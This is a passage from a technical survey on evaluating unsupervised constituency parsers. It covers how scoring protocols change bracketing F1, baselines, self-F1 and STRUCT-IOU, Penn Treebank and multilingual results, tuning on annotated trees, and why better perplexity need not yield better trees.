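Every tree contains the whole-sentence span, so a model gets it right without learning anything. Counting it raises the right-branching tree's score in the example from 57 to 67 and the left-branching tree's from 29 to 44. Recent work mostly leaves it out.

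A smaller difference between scoring methods is how they count spans with two labels. In *she wants to leave early*, the Penn Treebank marks *to leave early* as both a clause and a verb phrase. Li, Cao and colleagues count such a span once in their own metrics, but Evalb, a widely used scoring program, counts it twice. They also report that Evalb counts whole-sentence spans, whereas Kim, Rush and colleagues say it discards them. Naming Evalb therefore does not fully specify how a paper scored its trees.

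Researchers also average F1 in two ways. Sentence-level (macro) F1 is the mean of the sentences' F1 scores. Corpus-level (micro) F1 pools the spans from all sentences before computing F1, which gives long sentences more weight. Suppose the right-branching tree matches 2 spans in the example above (P = 4, R = 3) and 3 spans in a 20-word sentence (P = 18, R = 12). The two sentences score 57 and 20, so sentence-level F1 is 39. Corpus-level F1 is 2 · 5 / (22 + 15), or 27.

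Sentence-level averaging needs a rule for very short sentences. A two-word sentence has no spans apart from the whole sentence, so its F1 is 0/0, and the scoring program must either assign a value or skip the sentence.

Short sentences are easier because they have fewer possible trees. Li, Cao and colleagues found that right-branching trees reach a sentence-level F1 of 54.2 on test sentences of up to ten words and 39.6 on all test sentences, and they recommend reporting both scores.

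Some researchers binarise the reference, splitting its flat constituents by a fixed rule until every constituent has two parts. This raises the maximum score to 100, but the score then depends partly on the rule, which adds groupings the annotators did not mark. The left-branching tree in the example scores 25 if the rule turns *the old man* into (the (old man)), and 50 if it produces ((the old) man).

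Punctuation matters most for the right-branching baseline. If a full stop is added to the example, the right-branching tree groups *dog* with the full stop, and all of its larger spans also end in the full stop. The Penn Treebank attaches a final full stop at the top of the tree, so its spans *the dog* and *saw the dog* end before the full stop. With the whole-sentence span excluded, the baseline's score falls from 57 to 0, even though the branching rule has not changed.

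Removing punctuation before scoring avoids this, but models may still be trained on text with punctuation, which often marks the edge of a phrase. When Kim, Rush and colleagues trained their model on text without punctuation, it did no better than right-branching trees.

A model's score also depends on the data it is given. The constituent-context model, a statistical method from 2002, normally reads part-of-speech tags assigned by human annotators. When Li, Cao and colleagues trained and tested it on short sentences, its Evalb score was 70.1 with those tags and 57.3 with words instead. The model's original evaluation used the same sentences for training and testing.

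Cao and colleagues follow a now-common protocol. They remove punctuation, merge constituents that cover the same words, ignore whole-sentence spans, compare against the original reference trees and average the scores by sentence. Li, Cao and colleagues recommend Evalb instead, because small differences between home-made implementations change the results.

### Why the same baseline scores 16.5 and 39.8

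On the Penn Treebank test section, right-branching trees have an F1 of 16.5 in *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* and 39.8 in *StructFormer*. Building these trees requires no training, so the difference has to come from the scoring.

Drozdov and colleagues repeat the figure of 16.5 and describe the protocol behind it, which keeps punctuation and binarises the reference trees. Kim, Rush and colleagues, who reproduced this setup, add that it counts whole-sentence spans and averages by sentence. The figure of 39.8 comes from scoring without punctuation. Kim, Dyer and Rush get almost the same figure, 39.5, when they use the original reference trees, average by sentence and leave out whole-sentence spans.

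Li, Cao and colleagues scored right-branching trees on the same test section under several combinations of these choices, always against the original references:

| Punctuation | Whole-sentence spans | Average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Ignored | Sentence | 39.58 |
| Removed | Ignored | Corpus | 35.88 |
| Removed | Counted | Corpus (Evalb) | 39.61 |
| Kept | Ignored | Sentence | 0.52 |
| Kept | Ignored | Corpus | 0.07 |
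| Kept | Counted | Corpus (Evalb) | 5.45 |
| Kept, then reattached | Ignored | Sentence | 38.98 |

Punctuation causes the gap. Keeping it lowers the baseline's score by 39 points, and reattaching it restores nearly all of them. Reattaching moves final punctuation to the top of the tree and each other mark to the smallest constituent that contains both neighbouring words.

The other choices partly hide this loss, since 16.5 is well above 0.52. Counting whole-sentence spans adds about 5 points under corpus averaging. Sentence averaging and binarised references presumably add the rest, but Li, Cao and colleagues did not test binarised references, so how much each adds is unknown. In the example with a full stop, counting the whole sentence raises the score from 0 to 20. Binarising the reference then raises it to 33 if the rule joins the full stop to *saw the dog* first, or lowers it to 17 if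 the rule adds the full stop last.

The effect of punctuation on scores can easily be mistaken for an effect of sentence length. *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* lists right-branching trees at 61.7 on a set of sentences of up to ten words and at 16.5 on the test section, but the short sentences have no punctuation. With punctuation removed throughout, Li, Cao and colleagues found a drop of only about 15 points between short test sentences and the full test set.

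No fixed correction can convert one protocol's scores into another's, because changing the protocol affects models differently. The unsupervised recurrent neural network grammar (URNNG) of Kim, Rush and colleagues generates a sentence and its binary tree together. It scores 40.7 in their own setup, which ignores punctuation, and 52.4 in the setup of Drozdov and colleagues, which keeps it. The right-branching baseline falls from 34.8 to 16.5, so URNNG's lead grows from 6 points to 36. URNNG learns to attach final punctuation at the top of the tree, so keeping punctuation does not hurt it the way it hurts the baseline.

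Copying scores between papers can therefore reverse a conclusion. *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* lists an F1 of 37.4 for PRPN, the language model that learns syntactic distances, and 16.5 for the right-branching baseline. *StructFormer* lists the same score for PRPN but 39.8 for the baseline. PRPN seems to beat the baseline by about 21 points in the first table and lose to it by about 2 in the second. At least one of the tables must combine scores computed under different protocols.

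### Baselines that need no model

An F1 score means little unless it is compared with the scores of trees built without using the words. The usual baselines are right-branching, left-branching, random and balanced trees. Balanced trees split every span as close to the middle as possible.

The strongest baseline depends on the language. Li, Cao and colleagues report that, without punctuation, right-branching trees score 39.6 in English and left-branching trees score 9.0. In Japanese, left-branching trees score 20.6 and right-branching trees score 6.4. A model that learned only which way a language branches could beat random trees in both languages.

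The protocol can also change which baseline is strongest. In *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models*, random and balanced trees both score 21.3 on the English test section, above the 16.5 for right-branching trees. The right-branching score is low mostly because of where those trees attach the full stops, so it does not show that English lacks a right-branching tendency.

It also helps to measure F1 between a model's trees and the baseline trees. Kim, Rush and colleagues found that URNNG's trees have an F1 of 68.3 with right-branching trees but only 40.7 with the treebank. When Li, Cao and colleagues trained URNNG on sentences of up to 40 words without punctuation, it scored 39.58 in all five runs, exactly the right-branching score. They concluded that it had mostly defaulted to right-branching trees.

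### Recall by phrase type

Two models can have the same F1 but find different constituents. Recall can be computed separately for each phrase type, for example as the share of the treebank's noun phrases that appear as spans in the predicted trees. Precision has no such breakdown because the predicted spans have no labels.

In tests by Kim, Rush and colleagues, URNNG and a tuned version of PRPN had nearly equal F1 scores of 40.7 and 41.2. URNNG found 77% of verb phrases and 40% of noun phrases, while PRPN found 27% of verb phrases and 64% of noun phrases. URNNG probably does well on verb phrases partly because it tends to produce right-branching trees. English verb phrases often run to the end of the sentence, as *saw the dog* does, and a right-branching tree contains every span that ends there.

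Recall for each constituent type needs its own baseline. In *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models*, random trees contain 22% of noun phrases and 16% of prepositional phrases. The number of examples also matters. The test section contains only one interjection phrase, so a single tree's recall for that type is either 0% or 100%.

### Self-F1

A model could also score badly because it has found a different grammar that works just as well. Williams and colleagues reasoned that such a model should find roughly the same grammar each time it is trained. They measured this with self-F1, the bracketing F1 between the trees of two training runs that differ only in their random starting point. With more than two runs, researchers average the score over all pairs. Two binary trees for a sentence have the same number of spans, so the self-F1 for that sentence is the proportion of spans that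 the trees share.

Low self-F1 is evidence against a hidden grammar. High self-F1 does not establish one, because a program that always outputs right-branching trees has a self-F1 of 100. Kim, Dyer and Rush trained four models four times each, including two PCFGs whose rule probabilities come from a neural network. One of these, the compound PCFG, adjusts the probabilities for each sentence.

| Model | F1 with treebank | F1 with right-branching trees | Self-F1 |
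|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN | 47.3 | 39.9 | 82.3 |
| ON-LSTM | 48.1 | 31.0 | 71.3 |
| Neural PCFG | 50.8 | 27.7 | 65.2 |
| Compound PCFG | 55.2 | 28.4 | 66.8 |

The most consistent model is the least accurate and the closest to right-branching trees. The greedy readout is biased toward such trees, which may account for some of PRPN's consistency. URNNG is more extreme, with a self-F1 of 92.3.

Runs can also agree on structure that is neither right-branching nor close to standard syntax. *Latent Tree Learning with Differentiable Parsers* (2018) reports self-F1 scores of 55.0 and 42.6 on two collections of sentence pairs, both higher than for random trees. The same models' trees matched those of the Stanford Parser, a conventional supervised parser, no better than random trees did.

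Momen infers from Williams and colleagues' discussion that a self-F1 above 65 is relatively high. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because chance agreement depends on sentence length and on how the readout builds trees. Zhang uses a safer comparison with random trees, which are built with ON-LSTM's splitting procedure but with the split points in random order.

### When more than one tree is acceptable

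The two binary trees given earlier for *I saw the man with the telescope* show how far a model's score can fall when it produces a valid alternative to the treebank's tree. Each has five spans below the whole sentence, and they share three: *saw the man with the telescope*, *with the telescope* and *the telescope*. If the treebank records the instrument tree and the model produces the owner tree, which groups *man with the telescope*, bracketing F1 is 60.

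Annotation conventions cause similar losses even when a sentence is unambiguous. If the reference leaves *the old man* flat, a model that splits it into *the* and *old man* loses precision, although many linguists would accept that split. Some reference trees are produced by a parser. Those for MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from several genres, come from the Stanford Parser, so F1 on MultiNLI measures agreement with another program, including its mistakes.

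Shi, Gimpel and Livescu (2024), in *Structured Tree Alignment for Evaluation of (Speech) Constituency Parsing*, argue that a mismatch with the annotation need not mean a poor parse, particularly for unsupervised models. They add that expert annotation can differ from the judgements of native speakers without linguistic training. This warning is fair, but a low F1 can equally result from a tree that makes no sense, so anyone who claims that a model found a valid alternative still has to show it.

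Shi and colleagues propose a more tolerant measure called STRUCT-IOU. They designed it for trees over speech, where the predicted word boundaries may be slightly off, but it also works on text. IoU stands for intersection over union, the length two spans share divided by the length they cover together. *The old man* and *the old man saw* share three words and cover four, so their IoU is 0.75, whereas bracketing F1 would give no credit for the near miss.

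The measure pairs nodes of one tree with nodes of the other. Each node can have at most one partner, and the pairing must preserve nesting: if one node contains another, their partners must do so too. Among the permitted pairings, an algorithm finds the one with the largest total IoU. Then

STRUCT-IOU = 2 · (total IoU of the paired nodes) / (number of nodes in both trees)

STRUCT-IOU counts single words as nodes, so ((the old) man) and (the (old man)) have five nodes each. The three words and the whole phrase match perfectly, which gives a total of 4. Matching *the old* with *old man* would add 1/3, but it would break the nesting unless *the* and *man* went unmatched. The best total is therefore 4, and STRUCT-IOU is 2 · 4 / 10 = 0.8. Bracketing F1 is 0 if the whole span is excluded and 50 if it is included.

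Shi and colleagues tested the measure on strings like *photos of friends of neighbours*, but with nine nouns joined by eight prepositions. Each prepositional phrase can modify the noun just before it or an earlier one. If every phrase modifies the nearest noun, the tree branches to the right. If every phrase modifies the first noun, the tree shares only 2 of its 16 spans with the right-branching one, namely the whole string and the last prepositional phrase.

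| Comparison with the reference | Bracketing F1 | STRUCT-IOU |
|---|---|---|
| Random trees, average | 27.3 | 61.9 |
| Least similar plausible tree | 12.5 | 63.6 |

F1 scores the plausible tree far below random ones. STRUCT-IOU scores it only 1.7 points above them, so it hardly separates a sensible analysis from nonsense here. Its lowest scores are also high, because the words match in any pair of trees. On the Penn Treebank, it ranks groups of sentences much as F1 does (rank correlation 0.82). But the trees being scored came from a supervised parser with an F1 of 94.4, and the correlation could be different for induced trees that score around 50.

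Parse-validity accounts for ambiguity by measuring the share of sentences whose predicted tree is allowed by the grammar that generated the data. Kemal and Lieck use it alongside gold-match, the share whose predicted tree is exactly the one that generated the sentence.

A model's parse-validity can be much higher than its rate of matching the generating tree. Under the four-rule grammar, the likelier tree for the telescope sentence has probability 60%. A model that outputs one tree per string can therefore match the generating tree at most 60% of the time on this sentence, even if it has learned the grammar perfectly and its parse-validity is 100%. F1 against a single tree also penalizes valid trees that differ from the reference. In Kemal and Lieck's experiment on an artificial language, the final models' F1 averaged 78 against the generating tree and 98 against the closest valid one.

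Parse-validity accepts any valid tree for a string, so a model that always picked the less likely owner reading would still get a perfect score. But one misplaced bracket makes a tree invalid, so a nearly correct tree counts the same as a random one. Baselines are as necessary here as for F1. In Kemal and Lieck's test data, random trees are valid for 15% of the strings and right-branching trees for 42%. The right-branching figure falls from 100% at three words to 8% at eight, so the overall percentage depends heavily on the mix of string lengths.

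Computing parse-validity requires a complete grammar that specifies which trees are allowed. Nobody has one for English, so researchers can use the measure only on artificial languages.

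## Results against human-annotated treebanks

The main test of an unsupervised parser on real text is how closely its trees match those in a treebank. On the Penn Treebank, the best average F1 has risen from about 48 for the first neural models to about 70. Better models account for some of this rise. The rest comes from combining older parsers, from using paraphrases written by large language models, and possibly from using annotated trees to choose settings.

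### Scores on the Penn Treebank

All scores below are sentence-level F1 on the test section, measured against the original reference trees with punctuation removed and whole-sentence spans ignored. The baselines and the scores up to 2019 come from Kim, Dyer and Rush, who retrained PRPN and ON-LSTM. The score of 70.2 comes from Park and Kim's *Probability Distribution Collapse* (2025), and the other scores come from *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (2026), by Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues.

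| Source of trees | Year | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random trees | – | 19.2 |
| Right-branching baseline | – | 39.5 |
| PRPN, retuned | 2017 | 47.3 |
| ON-LSTM, retuned | 2018 | 48.1 |
| Neural PCFG | 2019 | 50.8 |
| Compound PCFG | 2019 | 55.2 |
| Constituency tests | 2020 | 62.8 |
| Rank-PCFG | 2022 | 64.1 |
| SN-PCFG | 2023 | 59.7 (first published as 65.1) |
| SN-PCFG, semantic objective | 2024 | 67.3 |
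| Neural PCFG guided by three older parsers | 2025 | 70.2 |
| Holographic Neural PCFG | 2026 | 64.6 |
| Holographic Neural PCFG, semantic objective | 2026 | 68.1 |
| Best possible binary trees | – | 84.3 |

The table leaves out the 37.4 that other tables often give for PRPN, because its protocol is uncertain.

Before 2019, attempts to learn a PCFG from raw text by storing a separate number for each rule had mostly failed. Kim, Dyer and Rush scored below 35 with this method. Their neural PCFG makes the same assumptions about how sentences arise, but it gives each grammar symbol a vector and computes the rule probabilities from them. Rules can then share what the model learns, which made training much easier. The compound PCFG adds a vector for each sentence that adjusts all the rule probabilities. If the verb is *watched*, for example, the noun phrase after it is more likely to name a film.

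The neural PCFG has 30 phrase symbols, and later variants mainly added more. According to Park and Kim, Rank-PCFG scores 51.2 with 30 phrase symbols and 64.1 with 4,500. SN-PCFG makes large grammars practical to compute by assuming that a phrase's left and right parts are chosen independently once the phrase's own symbol is known.

Holographic Neural PCFG keeps that assumption but changes how the model scores a rule. SN-PCFG passes the symbol vectors through neural networks. Yamaki and colleagues instead combine the vector a of a phrase with the vector b of a possible part by a fixed operation, circular correlation:

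(a ⋆ b)ₖ = Σ aᵢ · bᵢ₊ₖ, where indices past the end wrap round to the start

The score for b as the left part is the dot product of this result with one learned vector, multiplied by a learned constant. The right part has its own learned vector. A softmax turns the scores of all candidates into probabilities. The operation depends on order. For example, if a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0), then a ⋆ b is (0, 1, 0) but b ⋆ a is (0, 0, 1). The model can therefore distinguish a prepositional phrase inside a noun phrase from a noun phrase inside a prepositional phrase. When Yamaki and colleagues replaced the operation with entry-by-entry multiplication, which ignores order, F1 fell from 64.6 to 50.9.

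The new model uses 99.94% fewer parameters to score rules than SN-PCFG, but it is less clear whether it parses English better. It scores 64.6 on English, which is higher than the 59.7 that Yamaki and colleagues got when they retrained SN-PCFG but lower than the 65.1 originally published for SN-PCFG. Both models do better with the semantic objective of Chen, He and colleagues, which rewards spans that recur in a language model's paraphrases.

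### Combining parsers and prompting language models

The highest score in the table depends on several parsers. Park and Kim noticed that many symbols in a neural PCFG end up with nearly the same rule probabilities, which makes them redundant, and redesigned the network to prevent this. With 30 phrase symbols, the redesigned model alone scored only 46.2, below the 52.3 they list for the ordinary neural PCFG. When they guided training with trees from three earlier unsupervised parsers, the redesigned model scored 69.4 and the ordinary one 68.3, so the trees account for nearly all of the gain. Both scores are much higher than those of the three parsers individually, which range from 54.0 to 60.4.

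Kim, Dyer and Rush saw a similar effect in 2019. They trained a recurrent neural network grammar, the model on which URNNG is based, on trees from their best compound PCFG, and then continued training it on sentences alone. F1 rose from 60.1 to 66.9. They suggest that the two models may have corrected each other's errors, as in an ensemble. Both figures are biased upward because the researchers chose the starting model by its F1 on annotated validation trees.

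Asking a large language model for a bracketed sentence has worked less well. GPT-3.5 scored 36.2 in English, below the right-branching baseline. That model is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models. A high score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, since its training text may include annotated trees.

### Why URNNG has three different scores

URNNG is missing from the main table because it trained on text with punctuation. Its published scores also come from different protocols, which a table can easily mix. Kim, Rush and colleagues reported both 40.7 and 52.4, and Kim, Dyer and Rush later rescored the trees from its best run and got 45.4.

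| URNNG | Right-branching trees | Average | Punctuation and whole-sentence spans | Reference trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.7 | 34.8 | Corpus | Ignored | Original |
| 45.4 | 39.5 | Sentence | Ignored | Original |
| 52.4 | 16.5 | Sentence | Counted | Binarised |

Switching from corpus to sentence averaging raises the scores of both URNNG and the right-branching baseline by 4.7 points, so averaging probably explains the difference between URNNG's scores of 40.7 and 45.4. URNNG leads the baseline by 5.9 points either way. Under the protocol that gives URNNG 52.4, its lead grows to 35.9 points, mostly because punctuation lowers the baseline's score, as described earlier.

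Yamaki and colleagues list URNNG's 40.7 among sentence-level scores, alongside 39.5 for right-branching trees, so URNNG seems to beat that baseline by only 1.2 points.

### A standardised comparison

Li, Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by training five models themselves and scoring them all the same way. PRPN, URNNG and DIORA are neural models. The other two were the constituent-context model (CCM) from 2002 and CCL, a 2007 parser that processes a sentence word by word. The researchers chose settings without using annotated trees. They tuned PRPN and URNNG by perplexity on validation text, allowing five days, and left DIORA at its defaults.

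These are the sentence-level F1 scores on all test sentences, without punctuation. The columns show the language and the maximum length of the training sentences.

| Model | English, 10 words | English, 40 words | Japanese, 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCM | 52.6 | 43.6 | 28.6 |
| CCL | 21.6 | 41.7 | 7.7 |
| PRPN | 21.7 | 45.5 | 17.3 |
| DIORA | 23.7 | 47.8 | 35.1 |
| URNNG | 38.6 | 39.6 | 6.9 |
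| Right-branching | 39.6 | 39.6 | 6.4 |
| Left-branching | 9.0 | 9.0 | 20.6 |

The oldest model, trained only on short sentences, has the highest English score. CCL scores highest, at 51.5, in another setting, where models train on text with punctuation and the marks are reattached for scoring. Li, Cao and colleagues concluded that the neural models had no clear advantage over the older ones, which also train in minutes instead of hours or days.

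The two strongest models used extra information, however. CCM takes human-assigned part-of-speech tags as input, and DIORA starts from word vectors that another model learned on a much larger corpus. With random vectors instead, DIORA's Evalb score fell from 49.4 to 42.6. The neural models may also have needed more tuning or more text.

The comparison shows that the score reported in a parser's own paper can poorly predict how it performs when someone else trains it without trees. It does not show that older methods can match scores in the sixties, because it did not include the compound PCFG or its successors.

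### How annotated trees enter unsupervised parsing

Most unsupervised parsers never train on trees, but their developers have often used trees to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Kim, Dyer and Rush, for example, chose the size of their grammar partly by F1 on validation trees, and acknowledge that their English results are arguably not fully unsupervised.

Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, measured how much tuning on annotated trees affects results. They tuned four unsupervised parsers using none, 15, 55 or all of the 1,700 annotated sentences in the Penn Treebank's standard validation section. For comparison, they gave the same trees to an existing supervised parser, using most for training and the rest for tuning (50 and five, respectively, when there were 55).

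| Parser | No trees | 15 | 55 | 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM | 39.0 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| DIORA | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| PRPN | 42.4 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| Compound PCFG | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Supervised | – | 42.1 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
| Supervised, with extra steps | – | 53.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |

These are Evalb scores without punctuation, so they do not belong in the main table. Trained on 55 trees, the supervised parser beats every unsupervised parser, including those tuned on all 1,700 trees. With the extra steps, 15 trees are enough.

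Those extra steps require no further annotation. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel made new training sentences by replacing a constituent in one sentence with one from another, whether or not the result was grammatical. They then used the parser to label raw sentences, trained a new parser on its output, and repeated this five times. Relabelling also improved all four unsupervised parsers, but only by 0.4 to 2.4 points on a separate section of the treebank.

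Tuning on annotated trees adds about 13 points to ON-LSTM but no more than 2.5 to any other model, and 15 trees provide most of the benefit. ON-LSTM learned its better trees from raw text, but a researcher without annotated trees would not have known which settings produced them.

The compound PCFG scored low for a different reason, which is that Shi, Livescu and Gimpel kept all 35,000 words in these tests. Kim, Dyer and Rush had kept only the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced the rest with a single token. About 80% of the rare word tokens are nouns or adjectives, so merging them may help the model identify word classes. A routine choice about vocabulary can therefore affect the score more than tuning on trees does.

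Shi, Livescu and Gimpel propose two protocols and recommend comparing parsers only within the same one:

- Use no trees at all during development. Choose settings by a measure such as perplexity or the stability of results across training runs.
- Use as few trees as possible, and report how well a supervised parser does when it trains on the same trees.

They add that unsupervised parsers may produce good trees that don't follow the treebank's conventions, in which case a downstream task such as machine translation might be a fairer test. In their own experiment, the supervised parser can learn from fifty trees that the annotators leave *the old man* flat, which the unsupervised parsers cannot learn from raw text. The unsupervised parsers also produce only binary trees, whereas the supervised parser can leave a phrase flat. So part of the supervised parser's lead reflects knowledge of the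 annotation scheme, though the experiment does not show how much.

A supervised parser trained on 1,700 trees can still improve. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) reports an F1 of 95 for the same parser, which normally trains on the treebank's full training section.

### Other languages

Kann, Mohananey and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Unsupervised Parsing Beyond English*, trained PRPN on four languages. They kept punctuation, so their scores are not comparable with those in the main table. PRPN scored 43 in English, 41 in German, 28 in Chinese and 17 in Arabic, while balanced trees scored between 12 and 14 in all four. PRPN's Arabic score had a standard deviation of 9 points across runs, so its lead over balanced trees there is weak evidence that it learned anything about Arabic phrases.

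The treebanks do not explain the differences, since a supervised parser that also works with syntactic distances scored between 77 and 88 in all four languages. Kann and colleagues suggest that PRPN's design favours languages like English. Consistent with this, increasing the training text from 2,500 to 12,500 sentences helped substantially in English but hardly at all in Arabic or German.

In a more recent and broader test, Yamaki and colleagues tuned Holographic Neural PCFG on English and used the same settings for ten other languages, so trees in those languages did not influence the settings. The scores below come from training on raw text without the semantic objective. The baseline is the higher of the left- and right-branching scores, and the ceiling is the best score any binary trees could get.

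| Language | Baseline | Model | Ceiling | Model as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.5 | 64.6 | 84.3 | 77% |
| Japanese | 29.4 | 59.5 | 76.5 | 78% |
| Chinese | 20.0 | 51.8 | 81.1 | 64% |
| French | 26.4 | 50.9 | 72.1 | 71% |
| German | 14.7 | 49.0 | 56.7 | 86% |
| Polish | 34.2 | 47.2 | 63.8 | 74% |
| Hebrew | 30.0 | 45.6 | 81.1 | 56% |
| Swedish | 30.4 | 44.6 | 64.4 | 69% |
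| Hungarian | 13.3 | 43.9 | 58.7 | 75% |
| Korean | 19.2 | 37.3 | 91.1 | 41% |
| Basque | 17.9 | 33.7 | 63.2 | 53% |

The model beats the baseline in every language. A parser that only favoured right-branching trees could not do that. The ranking changes when each score is compared with its ceiling, the maximum score the treebank's annotation allows. German scores 15.6 points below English but comes closer to its ceiling, because the German treebank leaves so many phrases flat. Korean has the highest ceiling and one of the lowest scores, so flat annotation can't be the reason for its low score.

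Japanese is written without spaces between words, so parsers usually receive text that another program has already split into morphemes, the smallest meaningful units. When Yamaki and colleagues supplied single characters instead, Holographic Neural PCFG still scored 58.9, while SN-PCFG fell from 58.1 to 44.7.

### Which phrases the models find

Recall by phrase type shows where English parsers have improved. The first two columns of scores come from Kim, Dyer and Rush, and the others from Yamaki and colleagues.

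| Phrase type | PRPN | Compound PCFG | SN-PCFG | Holographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 59% | 75% | 85% | 84% |
| Prepositional phrase | 57% | 69% | 63% | 82% |
| Adverb phrase | 33% | 53% | 75% | 76% |
| Adjective phrase | 44% | 40% | 66% | 71% |
| Subordinate clause | 50% | 56% | 54% | 69% |
| Verb phrase | 47% | 42% | 51% | 56% |

Verb phrases have improved least, although they are the second most common type in the test section. One likely reason is that many of them are long, because they often run to the end of a clause. Holographic Neural PCFG finds 91% of two-word constituents, 70% of those with seven to nine words and 25% of those with 20 or more. But length cannot be the only reason, because the model finds a larger share of subordinate clauses, which are often long too.

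Models with similar overall scores can differ greatly on particular types of phrase. In German, SN-PCFG scores 49.4 and the newer Holographic Neural PCFG 49.0, but SN-PCFG finds 99% of infinitives with *zu* (the equivalent of *to go*) and Holographic Neural PCFG only 56%. Holographic Neural PCFG makes up for this on other types. For example, it finds 61% of adjective phrases, compared with 38% for SN-PCFG.

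### What a score of 60 to 70 means

Even a binary tree that contains every constituent in the reference scores only the ceiling, so an F1 of 65 does not mean that the parser gets a third of the constituents wrong. For a single sentence, dividing a binary tree's F1 by the ceiling gives its recall. This is only approximate for averages, but it suggests that parsers scoring 60 to 70 find about 71% to 83% of the treebank's constituents. Holographic Neural PCFG's results by length imply a recall of 74% across the whole test section, close to the 77% that this method predicts. By the same method, right-branching trees would find about 47% of the constituents and random trees about 23%.

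A score in this range is good evidence that a parser finds English phrases, since random trees and right-branching trees both score far lower. It is weaker evidence that the parser recovers the structure of whole sentences, because about 62% of the constituents in the test section have six words or fewer. A parser can score well by finding these short phrases while often misplacing the long ones that contain them.

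The score also does not show that the structure came from raw text alone. The supervised parser that saw 55 trees reached 61.2 on a similar measure, so even a little annotation can help a lot. The three highest parser scores in the main table (67.3, 68.1 and 70.2) depend on paraphrases from a large language model or on trees from other parsers. A parser that uses either one learns from more than the sentences in its training corpus, although neither is human annotation.

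The remaining gap to the ceiling also reflects limits of the model and training method, not only what can't be learned from raw text. When Park and Kim guided their 30-symbol model with the treebank's own trees, it reached an F1 of 73.7, only 4.3 points higher than with trees from unsupervised parsers and still more than 10 points below the ceiling.

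## Why a better perplexity need not mean better trees

Most of the grammar-based parsers compared above learn by making their training text as probable as possible. Researchers who want to avoid annotated trees also tend to use perplexity to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Both practices rely on the assumption that a model that predicts words better also groups them better. This is sometimes true but not guaranteed.

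### Two grammars with the same perplexity

Imagine a language in which every sentence has three words. The first is *dogs* or *cats*, the second is *chase* or *watch*, the third is *birds* or *mice*, and each choice is a fair coin toss. Here are two grammars for it:

- Grammar A: S → N VP, VP → V O
- Grammar B: S → X O, X → N V

In both grammars, N, V and O can each be one of two words, each with probability 1/2, and the rules listed have probability 1. Grammar A produces (dogs (chase birds)), and grammar B produces ((dogs chase) birds). Both give each of the eight sentences a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, so both have a perplexity of (1/8)^(−1/3) = 2 per word.

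A linguist would group the verb with its object. Against that reference, grammar A has an F1 of 100 and grammar B an F1 of 0, because excluding the whole sentence leaves only one span to score in a three-word tree. More text would not help distinguish the grammars, since both assign the same probability to every sentence.

One grouping can give raw text a lower perplexity than another if the words depend on each other and the grammar is small. Suppose the subject is *children* or *adults*, and the rest of the sentence is either *eat bread* or *drink water*. The four possible sentences now each have probability 1/4. Grammar A can match this distribution by giving VP one rule for each verb and its object, which brings its perplexity down to 4^(1/3), or about 1.59. Grammar B generates the verb inside X and the object outside it. With a single symbol X, these choices are independent, so half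 the probability goes to sentences like *children eat water*, and the perplexity stays at 2.

In this example, the grammar with the better perplexity also has the better tree. But if grammar B has two symbols, one for *children eat* and *adults eat* and another for *children drink* and *adults drink*, its perplexity is also 1.59. A grammar with the wrong tree can therefore match the perplexity of one with the right tree if it has enough symbols to carry the necessary information.

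Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012), in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, asked whether unlimited text would determine a grammar's rule probabilities. They call a model identifiable if only finitely many settings fit the text. They allow more than one because renaming the symbols always gives an equivalent grammar. To test a model, they start from random rule probabilities and check whether some small change would leave the probability of every sentence the same. For PCFGs without further restrictions, they found such changes for sentences of three, four and five words, and they believe the same holds for all lengths.

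The result changes if the grammar chooses the left and right parts of a phrase independently. The rule probabilities are then identifiable from sentences of at least three or four words, depending on which statistics of the text the learner uses. SN-PCFG and the Holographic Neural PCFG of Yamaki and colleagues make the same independence assumption, but this does not establish that text determines their trees. The models that Hsu and colleagues tested begin by picking a tree shape at random, with equal probability for every shape. The result also assumes that such a grammar generated the text, which is not true of English.

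### Training runs that end with different trees

If several grammars fit the text equally well, the random starting values in training may decide which one a model learns. In *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction*, Park and Kim (2024) call a grammar ambiguous if two sets of probabilities for the same rules give every training sentence the same probability but prefer different trees for at least one sentence.

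They prove that this ambiguity always exists if the grammar has only one word class T, meaning that every word comes from the same symbol. Take a grammar with one phrase symbol N and three rules:

| Rule | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| N → N T | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| N → T N | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| N → T T | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For a three-word sentence, version 1 gives the left-branching tree 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the right-branching tree 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, each multiplied by the probabilities of the three words. Version 2 swaps these numbers, so the total is 0.24 times the word probabilities in both versions. The two versions also give equal totals for longer sentences, because the first two rule probabilities affect the total only through their sum.

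The proof doesn't cover real grammars, which have dozens or thousands of word classes. But Park and Kim point out that the proof's condition also holds if all rule probabilities start equal. If training began close to that point, the likelihood would do little to favor one branching direction over the other.

Their evidence for larger grammars is experimental. They trained Rank-PCFG 32 times with 4,500 phrase symbols, changing only the random starting point. F1 averaged 57.4 with a standard deviation of 6.0, and the best run reached 66.8. Likelihood and F1 were almost uncorrelated across the runs, so picking the run with the best likelihood would have been little better than picking one at random.

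Park and Kim also argue that more symbols create more grammars of similar quality, and so more variation. The standard deviation rises from 3.1 with 30 phrase symbols to 6.0 with 4,500, but it is 9.6 with only five, so the number of symbols can't be the whole explanation.

In another experiment, they guided training by giving extra weight to the spans in trees from a single source. Lower values in the last column mean the text is more probable. NBL-PCFG is a grammar whose rules also depend on particular words.

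| Source of guiding trees | F1 | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
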